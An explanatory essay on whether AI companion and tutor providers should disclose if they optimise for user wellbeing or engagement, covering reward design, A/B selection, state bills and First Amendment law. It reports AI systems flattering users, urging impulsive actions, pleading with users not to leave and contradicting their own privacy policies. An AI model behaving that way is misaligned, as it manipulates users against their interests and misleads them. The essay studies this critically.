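# Disclosing whether AI companions and tutors are optimised for user wellbeing or for engagement

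## What AI companions and tutors are, and what it means to optimise them

AI companions and tutors are conversational AI systems. A companion is built or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship, and a tutor is built or used to help someone learn. Companies tune both towards goals, such as a student's progress or the number of people who return each day, and users usually can't tell which goals a company has chosen.

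*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with a user telling a companion app, "It's time for me to head out." The app replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It could instead have just wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which is roughly the reply the study used as a comparison. Both replies are friendly, and a modern language model can easily write either. The user sees the reply but not the reason for it. People may have rated clingy replies highly during training, an employee may have written an instruction to keep conversations going, or a version of the app with such replies may have done better in an experiment. The model may also simply have reproduced the way characters talk in fiction. A rule requiring the company to explain the reply would have to cover all of these causes.

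### Companions, tutors, and assistants that serve as both

Replika, Character.AI and Chai are designed as companions. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) says such products are usually built from a large language model (software that produces text a word or so at a time) inside three layers: a written persona, a store of memories about the user, and a set of human-like cues. According to court documents that Rijo cites, Character.AI's cues included typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. Companion apps also raise subjects unprompted. California and New York have each defined these products in law, but their definitions differ. A purpose-built tutor can use the same sort of model with instructions to teach, such as giving a hint before an answer or asking the student to show working.

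A good deal of companionship and tutoring, though, happens in general-purpose assistants, which people also use to write emails and plan meals. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about a million messages that adults sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be some 50 million a day.

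Counting people instead of messages gives a much larger proportion. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group consider the assistant a friend. The 27% covers a broad range of uses, including seeking advice on important life issues and role-playing.

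The widest recent survey of young people is Gallup's, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers caution that they cannot tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, resulted from it, or shared a cause with it. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have also tried a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

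The overlap between the roles of tutor and companion complicates any disclosure. A pupil who asks for help with fractions and then mentions a falling-out with a friend is using the same chat first as a tutor and then as a companion. The same model may well answer both messages, and the provider (the company that offers the system to users) may have chosen that model using a single set of measures. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) observe in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* that open-ended assistants are hard to understand through application domains fixed in advance. A disclosure duty that applied only to products labelled "companion" or "tutor" would face the same difficulty.

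### Where a system's behaviour comes from

Optimising a system means favouring the replies or versions that do best on some measure. Providers and developers do this in several places, and the measure can differ from place to place.

A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At this stage nobody has chosen between the two farewells. The text includes novels and chat logs in which some people say goodnight and others beg a lover to stay, so the pretrained model can write either farewell.

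The developer narrows that range in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Preference training is the part that relies on ratings by people, or by a second model that predicts people's ratings.

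The weights on the signals matter as much as the list of them. In the simplest version, a reply's total is a weighted sum:

score = w × benefit + (1 − w) × approval

Here "benefit" is a judge's estimate of whether the reply serves the user, "approval" is a prediction of whether the user will press thumbs-up, and w lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the plain goodbye scores 0.8 for benefit and 0.4 for approval, while the "one more thing" reply scores 0.3 and 0.9. The plain goodbye has the higher combined score when w is 0.7 (0.68 to 0.48) but the lower one when w is 0.3 (0.52 to 0.72). Two companies could therefore truthfully publish the same pair of signals and, by using different values of w, train their systems to favour opposite replies.

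The system prompt comes after training. It contains the provider's standing instructions, which its software sends to the model with every message. A provider that rents its model from another company may have no control over the earlier stages. The prompt is also the quickest thing to change. When OpenAI wanted to reduce the problems caused by an update in April 2025, it rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night, whereas returning to the previous model took about 24 hours. On companion platforms, other users write some of the text that sets a character's manner. Character.AI had more than eighteen million user-created characters by Rijo's count, so a character that tries to stop a user from leaving may do so because another user wrote it that way.

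Memory and notifications are parts of the product outside the model. Memory is a store of details from earlier conversations that the software adds to new ones, so two people can send the same message to the same model and get different replies. OpenAI reported cases in which memory worsened sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests), though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Notifications reach people outside conversations. A companion app might send "I was thinking about you" at ten in the evening. Prompts can also encourage people to stop. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced pop-ups that ask people in long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. Someone has to decide when such messages appear and what measure to use when adjusting them.

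Providers also run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An A/B test helps a provider decide which model to give everyone, though it doesn't change the models themselves. Over many releases, this amounts to selection, even if no usage figures are used in training. A provider could therefore accurately say "we do not train on engagement" even if it had chosen every version of its product for engagement.

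Business targets influence which of those results count as a success. Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three benefit from longer use. Rijo cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of companion users pay for a subscription, which pushes providers towards advertising. General assistants can have similar incentives. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) connected the growth of personal conversations on ChatGPT with OpenAI's young advertising business. Such targets can shape a product without appearing in the training code, for example when a manager with a retention goal chooses between two candidate versions.

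### Intention, selection and effect

People arguing about whether a product is "designed for wellbeing" tend to confuse three separate facts: what the provider intends, what its selection process favours and what then happens to users.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, shows the difference between what a developer intends, what its training and release decisions select for, and how the product affects users. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI released it after users in the A/B test had liked it. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI named worries about mental health and emotional over-reliance but gave no measurements of how users had fared. Such measurements would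 take evidence beyond transcripts, which can show that a model flatters but not what months of flattery do to a person.

The mismatch can also help users. Suppose a tutoring company cares only about profit, and its customers are schools that renew their contracts when scores rise on an exam the company cannot influence. The company selects for learning because that leads schools to renew, and pupils may benefit.

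A system's objective, which sits between the provider's intention and the system's effect, is what the system has to do well on to get through training, product tests and business review. The measure is often a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something harder to count, such as a thumbs-up for benefit. A provider's mission statement is evidence of its intention, but weak evidence of the objective and weaker still of the effect.

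### How engagement relates to wellbeing

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things like session length, messages sent and return visits. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes over time, including their mood, relationships, autonomy and, for a student, learning. Providers' servers automatically log engagement but not wellbeing, so providers are strongly tempted to use engagement as a proxy for wellbeing, which is sometimes harmless.

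Return visits and learning can rise together, as when a student opens an AI tutor every evening for three weeks before an exam and understands more each week. OpenAI relies on cases like this when it says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is useful.

Suppose the user who had to head out was going to bed, but stayed for the one more thing and was still typing an hour later. The longer session increased engagement but was worse for the user's wellbeing, because they lost an hour's sleep and didn't leave when they had decided to.

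Engagement and wellbeing can also be unrelated. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Someone might add to that rise by converting recipe quantities with ChatGPT instead of a calculator, without being better or worse off in any way that matters. We can't tell this cook from the student or the person who lost sleep by counting messages.

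A provider can therefore promise not to chase "time spent" and still optimise for engagement. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI plays down time and clicks in favour of whether people leave "having done what you came for", but it adds return visits, which also measure engagement. Whether people have done what they came for is also a better test for some uses than others. Someone who wants to understand a lab report can finish, but someone who wants company has no obvious point at which they are done. If that person makes friends and stops opening the app, this counts as a loss in the return-visit figures.

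### Telling users it is a machine, and telling them what it is for

An AI-status notice informs users that they are talking to a machine. An objective disclosure explains what the provider optimises the system for and how it settles conflicts between goals. Either farewell could appear under an accurate AI-status notice, and a user who knows the companion is software would not learn from the notice why it asked them to stay.

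OpenAI's statement goes well beyond an AI-status notice, because it names things the company monitors and things it claims not to value. But it falls short of a full disclosure of what the company optimises for. The company writes that "Our goals are aligned with yours", which assumes there are no conflicts to settle. Users do not learn which signals enter training, how much weight each one has, or what the company does when the version that brings more people back also serves them worse.

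An invented example of the missing kind of sentence is "We release whichever version of this companion more users return to within a week, unless our reviewers find that it discourages people from leaving." A parent could object to that rule, and an auditor with access to the release records could check whether the company follows it.

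## Deciding whether to require disclosure

American lawmakers have mostly proposed weaker rules than a requirement to disclose what a chatbot is optimised for. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March 2026, and nearly all of them would require a notice that the user is talking to an AI. A smaller group would require public reports on safety protocols or incidents. There are several separate arguments for going further and requiring that disclosure, and some are much stronger than others.

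Three organisations have taken positions relevant to this question, though none proposes or rejects requiring providers to disclose what their products are optimised for. One is Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a research arm of the state legislature. Its chief policy analyst told Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that legislators sent JCOTS two chatbot bills to study after both had failed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) concluded that the observable risks justify legislation even though the science is unsettled. It recommends rules on design features together with mandatory transparency, under which providers would file risk assessments, incident reports and complaint figures with state agencies.

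ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, also favours transparency but wants parents to make most of the decisions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its analyst Ambrose (2026) opposes duties of care and bans on sycophancy, and considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, is mainly concerned with how legislators write the rules. Its testimony on a Washington State bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), asked for clearly defined, objective and testable requirements about concrete product features.

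### The case for disclosure

Users of AI companions and tutors may never find out whether the product served them well. A person who has grown lonelier over a year of nightly conversations can't compare that year with one spent without the companion, and a student who passes an exam can't tell how much another tutor would have taught them. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers have to take the quality on trust even after using them.

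Competition for satisfied users won't reward the better adviser if people prefer one that advises them badly. In a study in *Science* that Ambrose cites, users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. Ambrose treats this as a reason to leave sycophancy alone, since many people come for affirmation. A statement of objectives is only indirect evidence of quality, because a tutor selected for learning may still teach badly, but buyers who can't observe quality have little else to go on.

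Companions also invite a more personal trust than most software does. Between people, steady warmth is some evidence of goodwill, because few of us can fake concern every night for a year. A language model can produce the same warmth whether its provider chose that warmth to benefit users or to retain them. JCOTS calls this emulated empathy and thinks people respond to it because humans are primed to read social cues in language. The trust can also grow without anyone seeking it, as in a six-month study JCOTS describes, where participants often drifted from using a chatbot for tasks into something more intimate. Asking the companion about its purposes can't replace disclosure by the provider, because another study that JCOTS cites found that companion chatbots routinely contradicted their own privacy policies.

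The argument from consent doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. Suppose an adult spends four hours every evening with a companion and is better for it. They still started without knowing that the company chose this personality because the people who tried it came back more often. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a court brief about training data, similarly argues that transparency laws let users make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens. We also deal all day with people whose motives we don't know, such as a friendly waiter, but diners know roughly what a restaurant wants from them, while a companion's user has to guess. The argument supports making the information available to those who want it more than it supports interrupting everybody's conversation with it.

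Schools and parents have a stronger claim to know, because they choose for someone else and usually don't see the conversations. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* says that AI systems have formed relationships with children that parents cannot see or control, and asks Congress to require recurring child-safety disclosures. ITIF's preferred remedy, parental controls, also depends on parents having information. A parent deciding whether to switch off notifications would choose better if they knew whether the provider times them to help a child keep up with homework or to bring the child back to the app.

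Regulators can also hold companies to their public statements. State attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers, and JCOTS points to a $375 million verdict that New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. A precise claim about how a provider chooses what to release is easier to prove false than "we care about your wellbeing". But if disclosure is voluntary, verdicts like New Mexico's also give companies a reason to say less, and a duty to disclose removes that option.

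The last argument is about evidence. JCOTS draws on the history of social media, where companies kept the data, independent research went slowly, and voluntary safeguards often didn't work as intended. It expects the same with chatbots unless the law requires companies to release information. Disclosing objectives would help a little, because researchers who knew that one companion had been selected for how often users returned and another had not could compare how their users fared. But the disclosure itself would contain no data on how users fared, so this argument is stronger for the incident reports and risk assessments that JCOTS recommends than for disclosure of objectives.

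### Objections that bear on how to write the rule

Because engagement and wellbeing can rise together, a form that made providers choose one or the other would collect false answers. Ambrose contrasts an educational companion that celebrates an A on a test with a companion that becomes sad or distant when the user misses a day, though both encourage people to come back. JCOTS makes a similar point about follow-up questions, which can help someone learn or draw them into a conversation that goes on far too long. A form could still require providers to explain what they do when the version people return to most also serves them worse. The provider then has to choose which version to release, whether or not it has a rule for doing so.

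A related complaint is that "wellbeing" is too vague to put in a law. The Reason Foundation objected to the phrase "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" in the Washington bill because courts would have to judge tone and intent. Ambrose notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. If the state settles such questions, it may end up telling adults how much company they ought to want from software. A disclosure rule can avoid most of this by requiring providers to say which measures they use, such as surveys of users' mood or tests that students retake a month later. A provider that uses no such measures would have to say so, and an adult who wants a flattering companion could still have one. But if a statute reserves the words "optimised for wellbeing" for products that deserve them, someone still has to decide which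 products do.

People who want stronger rules fear that lawmakers will require disclosure instead. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that companies often run on an engagement model and design their bots to create attachment and emotional dependence. If that is right, accurately disclosing the engagement model would not reduce the harm. The SAFE BOTs Act, a federal proposal, is an example of how disclosure could displace stronger rules. According to JCOTS, it would require AI-status notices, break reminders and some safety policies for minors, and stop states from passing laws on the same matters.

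The Future of Privacy Forum found that the early state laws concentrated on AI-status notices and crisis protocols, while the 2026 bills added limits on engagement optimisation. Requiring notices has not so far stopped states from considering stricter rules, though the record is short and concerns a different sort of disclosure. Legislators should make sure that disclosure does not become a legal defence. The Reason Foundation proposed a defence, with some exceptions, for operators that give AI-status notices, keep the system from claiming to be human and maintain a crisis protocol. If a legislature extended such a defence to disclosures of what a system is optimised for, a provider could gain protection simply by admitting that it optimises for engagement.

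The most practical worry is that providers will write something true but useless. California's law AB 2013, for example, requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups, such as public material, partnerships and information from users, and that xAI's summary is also broad. An illustrator can't learn from it whether a particular drawing was used to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. Providers required to give a general description of their objectives would probably be just as vague, writing something like "we aim to be helpful and safe".

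Here the Reason Foundation's standard is useful to people who want more regulation than it does. A disclosure law could ask narrow questions:

- Did return visits, session length or message counts affect which version you released?
- Which user signals enter preference training?
- When two measures conflicted, which one decided?
- When did any of these answers last change?

A provider can lie in reply to these, but it can't easily be vague.

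Narrow questions are more likely to touch on trade secrets. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI says AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models. California responds that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Objectives are probably less sensitive than datasets. A rival learns little from hearing that a company counts return visits, which OpenAI already says it does. The exact weights on each signal would be more useful to a rival, so a law could require companies to publish the order of priority and show the weights to an auditor in confidence, though the public would then be relying on the auditor.

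Legislators face a similar choice about whether to exempt small firms from the cost of disclosure. AB 2013 has no size threshold. One of the failed Virginia bills covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, and the other covered anyone who offered a companion chatbot in the state. A threshold spares start-ups but may exempt the products that most need attention. JCOTS cites a test of 25 chatbots in simulated adolescent health crises, in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. Answering four questions about decisions already made costs little, and a small provider that rents its model could say which decisions it doesn't control. A threshold makes more sense for a requirement to commission a study of users' wellbeing, which is expensive. Neither a firm's size nor its type of product justifies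 the cost of filling in a different form for every state, so Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of state rules is a good reason for a common form.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, because making a company publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests that courts use. Under strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what someone says, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Commercial speech gets an easier test, from the *Central Hudson* case, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest without being more extensive than necessary. The easiest test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, and most disclosure laws judged under it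 survive. It allows the state to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The dispute is therefore largely about which test applies, which has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A compulsory warning that companions damage mental health could be challenged for the same reason while the research remains unsettled.

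In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked much of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that writing a belief into a company policy does not turn it into commercial speech (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). The same court blocked another California law, which made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content.

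States have done better in court when they required companies to report on their own products and conduct. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's reporting rules on individual prescription drugs as commercial speech and rejected the manufacturers' First Amendment claim. On November 9, 2026, it made a similar distinction in ruling on California's climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court declined to block required reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but found that requiring reports on indirect emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, and on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment.

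xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of AI training data, is the closest case to one about disclosing what an AI is optimised for. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI might still win. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), in a brief supporting California, compare the summaries to an ingredient label and argue for *Zauderer*. When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

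These cases suggest that a requirement to disclose a product's objective could be upheld or blocked, depending on how it is worded. The question "Which measures decided your last release?" concerns a company's own conduct, as the emissions and drug-pricing rules do. "What risks does your companion pose to users' wellbeing?" looks much more like the child-risk reports that the court blocked. Even a request to define wellbeing may call for an opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie them to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The four narrow questions would fit that advice.

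The Supreme Court may change the tests. The drug manufacturers have asked it to review the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Court invited the federal government's views in June, which it does for about a dozen petitions a term. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the Court would decide whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting requirement. The credence-good argument relies on that interest. If the Court rejected that interest as a justification, states would have to rely on preventing deception, and the argument about simulated care would become the more useful one in court.

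### Disclosure compared with the alternatives

A legislature can also leave companions and tutors to existing law, ban particular features, or impose a duty of care, which requires providers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The regulator needs different knowledge under each of these policies.

| Policy | What the regulator must know | How it most easily fails |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Whether a past statement misled people, or a product injured someone | People are hurt before the evidence appears |
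| Objective disclosure | Whether the statement matches the provider's training and release records | The statement is true and nobody acts on it |
| Feature bans | Which features do harm, and whether a product contains them | The provider gets the same effect from another feature |
| Duty of care | Which harms a provider should foresee, and which precautions are reasonable | Providers can't tell in advance what complies |

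Without a new disclosure rule, general consumer law would still apply. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company led consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. But investigators start such cases with little inside information. JCOTS says hard evidence about social media emerged gradually, through whistleblowers, journalism and lawsuits.

Feature bans work best when anyone can see the feature. Ambrose describes a Colorado measure against points or rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which an inspector could find by using the app. Proposals in New York and California to ban outputs that prioritise flattery or are "excessively sycophantic" would require an inspector to judge tone. JCOTS supports rules on features but concedes that there is little evidence yet of general causal links between particular features and harm. A ban also doesn't change how a provider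 chooses which version to release. If it removes clingy farewells but keeps releasing whichever version brings most people back, it will tend to find another way to keep them. Feature rules may also face free-speech challenges in court, though Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* reports that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit left California's law on addictive feeds in place, with one exception.

A duty of care can cover harms that legislators did not foresee. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes a similar duty of loyalty, which would forbid providers to create emotional dependence. Ambrose objects that "harm" has no clear boundary, so cautious companies would cut off useful conversations about mental health or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. Under a duty of care, a regulator or court also has to settle the scientific question that disclosure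 lets it postpone.

Comparing a provider's statement with its release records takes skilled staff and access, but it doesn't require knowing what months of flattery do to a person. That difference matters in a state like Virginia, which according to JCOTS has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law. It makes disclosure a reasonable first step for the large middle range of products whose effects are uncertain. Disclosure is a poor answer to a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the harm is plain and a legislature has no reason to wait for informed customers to leave. Disclosure can also help enforce a duty of reasonable care. A provider that had publicly said it releases whichever companion brings the most users back would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care to prevent dependence.

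## Establishing what a system is optimised for

A provider may ask a compliance lawyer or a product manager to explain how it chose the latest version of its system. That person probably didn't train the model and may have missed the meeting that approved it. Asking colleagues won't be enough, because most know only their own part of the work. Whoever answers needs a record from every place where the company or one of its suppliers sets the system's behaviour.

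| Where behaviour is set | Record that shows the objective | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and example replies | List of datasets and filters, instructions to the people who write examples | The model's developer, often another company |
| Ratings | Guidelines for raters and the questions they answer | Data team or an outside vendor |
| Training reward | Every signal and its weight, for each training run | Engineers who do the post-training |
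| Ranking of candidate replies | What the ranking model learned to predict | Engineers who run the live service |
| System prompt and characters | Dated versions of the text, with a reason for each edit | Product team, or users who wrote characters |
| Memory, notifications and other features | Rules for when each one acts, and the measure used to adjust them | Product or growth team |
| A/B tests and release | Results for every candidate, and notes of the decision | Data scientists and whoever approved the release |
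| Business targets | Quarterly goals and bonus criteria | Executives |

A provider can be optimising for engagement even if the word appears in none of these records.

### Ratings and rewards

The meaning of "trained on human preferences" depends on what raters were asked to prefer, but people tend to skip the rating guidelines because the phrase sounds like a complete answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and openly states that the goal was engagement. Raters compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and a model trained on their choices supplied the main reward. A provider with the same guidelines could list "human preference" as its only training signal and leave out what the raters were looking for.

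Meta's engineers also built a model to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes. They used it to help pick example replies for an early stage of training. They didn't use it directly in reinforcement learning, the later stage that updates a model towards higher-scoring replies, because such predictions proved too easy to game. Someone who checked only the reinforcement learning reward would therefore miss the earlier use.

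With engagement added, the earlier weighted sum of benefit and approval becomes:

R = aS + bE + cW

R is the reward for a reply, and a, b and c are the weights. S is a measure of satisfaction, such as the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. E is a measure of engagement, such as the predicted chance that the user writes back. W is the reply's effect on the user's wellbeing.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the weights Meta gave to different objectives when training three versions of a model for its general assistant. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and none had a term for wellbeing. The weight on "Love", a prediction of whether the user would add a heart to the reply, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

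The team chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. An honest engineer might still file hearts under S, because they look like a measure of satisfaction. A list of signals and weights wouldn't show why the team chose them, so the person answering should also ask for the analysis behind each signal.

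A signal can also lose influence while its weight stays the same. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54% when the weight on Love rose to 0.3. That version received 28% more hearts from real users and scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

### Why wellbeing drops out of the reward

Even when a provider wants to include wellbeing, c tends towards zero because measurements of W arrive late and cost a lot. Suppose a companion sends a user 20 replies a day for 30 days, and she then fills in a wellbeing survey. The provider has 600 observations of whether she wrote back and one of how she is doing. If only one user in a hundred answers the survey, the provider has one answer for every 60,000 replies. Each answer doesn't show which replies helped, or whether any did, since the user may also have changed jobs or made a friend that month.

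This is a problem because reward-based training depends on the differences between possible replies to the same message:

R₁ − R₂ = a(S₁ − S₂) + b(E₁ − E₂) + c(W₁ − W₂)

A provider that can't predict how two ways of saying goodnight would affect her month has to give them about the same W. The last bracket is then close to zero, and the wellbeing term has almost no effect, whatever the value of c. If two replies differ by 0.2 on predicted satisfaction and by 0.01 on predicted wellbeing, satisfaction has twenty times the influence even when the weights are equal. A truthful account of the reward therefore has to include how much each signal varies between replies as well as its weight.

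Engineers who see an expensive term that changes nothing will be inclined to remove it. They may also set the weights by experiment, training several models and keeping the one that does best in a week-long test. A week is usually too short to show the benefit of a higher c but long enough to show any loss of engagement, so they end up choosing a lower c. Han and colleagues warn that even retention, which servers log automatically, can be much harder to model than hearts because it takes so long to observe.

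*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a credit-assignment problem, meaning that nobody can tell which of many earlier replies deserves credit for a later result. Developers rely instead on plentiful signals, such as engagement and immediate approval. The paper's example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. Telling her that the other person is probably just busy is reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating any single reply would not reveal this effect.

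They argue that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, and they suggest three substitutes for the missing signal:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for things that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective or keeping sympathy separate from agreement.
- A costlier one is to train a second model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out, and to use its predictions as rewards along the way.
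- The most expensive is to follow people up and train on comparisons between whole conversations, preferring those that users regret less.

The paper is a proposal and does not report training a model in any of these ways. Even the easiest signal to collect is a proxy, and Anderson and colleagues accept that someone would have to check it against outcomes that matter. They also concede that follow-up surveys are hard to do well and raise privacy concerns, but note that engagement proxies already shape people's lives without any audit. A provider that reports a c above zero should at least say which substitute it used and whether it has compared that substitute with how its users fare.

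Anderson and colleagues would also require a provider that markets a wellbeing mode to disclose what each mode is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. One label per mode is not enough if the provider trains a mode on one measure and uses another to choose which version to release.

### Selecting replies and versions

An app can select for engagement without changing its chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on the companion app Chai. The researchers left the chatbot as it was and trained a second model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed the one that the second model rated most likely to keep the user talking. This lengthened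 the average conversation by up to 70%.

Any disclosure needs a more precise term than "engagement", because conversation length and retention can rise by very different amounts. In a month-long test, ranking replies by whether users were predicted to continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. Ranking them by whether users were predicted to accept the reply without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised retention by 30.3%.

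Companies can also optimise a system by choosing between whole versions of it. Suppose a provider trains 20 versions of a companion, none of them on any engagement signal, tries each on a random group of users, and releases the one with the most return visits. Suppose also that the versions' effects on return visits and on wellbeing each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the two correlate at −0.3, so versions that bring more people back tend to be slightly worse for them.

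The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the versions vary.) With a correlation of −0.3, a version's expected position on wellbeing is −0.3 times its position on return visits. For the released version, that gives:

expected return visits = +1.87

expected wellbeing = −0.3 × 1.87 = −0.56

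The statement "We do not train for engagement" is then true but misleading. The provider used no engagement data in training, but it has released a version that it should expect to be about half a standard deviation worse for users than its average candidate.

This result is an average, and about three times in ten the winner would be better for users than the typical candidate. Choosing from five versions instead of 20 would reduce the expected loss to 0.35 standard deviations. If the provider builds each new set of 20 versions from the previous winner, and each set varies as much as the first, the losses add up to about 2.2 standard deviations after four releases. The −0.3 is an assumption, and at +0.3 the same rule would make users better off by the same amounts. A provider has to measure wellbeing to find out which applies, but it can always say how many versions it compared and which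 measure it used to choose between them.

Meta's character models are a real example of this process, although Meta also pursued engagement in training. Nie and colleagues report that the company tested eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024, each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven raised both of Meta's measures, which were how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4%).

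The company chose parts of the training process in the same way, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because the resulting model got better engagement in an A/B test. An algorithm has no obvious objective, so a list of training signals would not reveal that the company chose this one for engagement. Nie and colleagues also list many things that Meta monitored, including safety violations, preachy replies and overuse of emojis, but no measure of how users fared. We therefore can't tell from the paper whether the more engaging characters were better or worse for people.

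### How OpenAI chose the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is well documented, partly because the company explained it in stages. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

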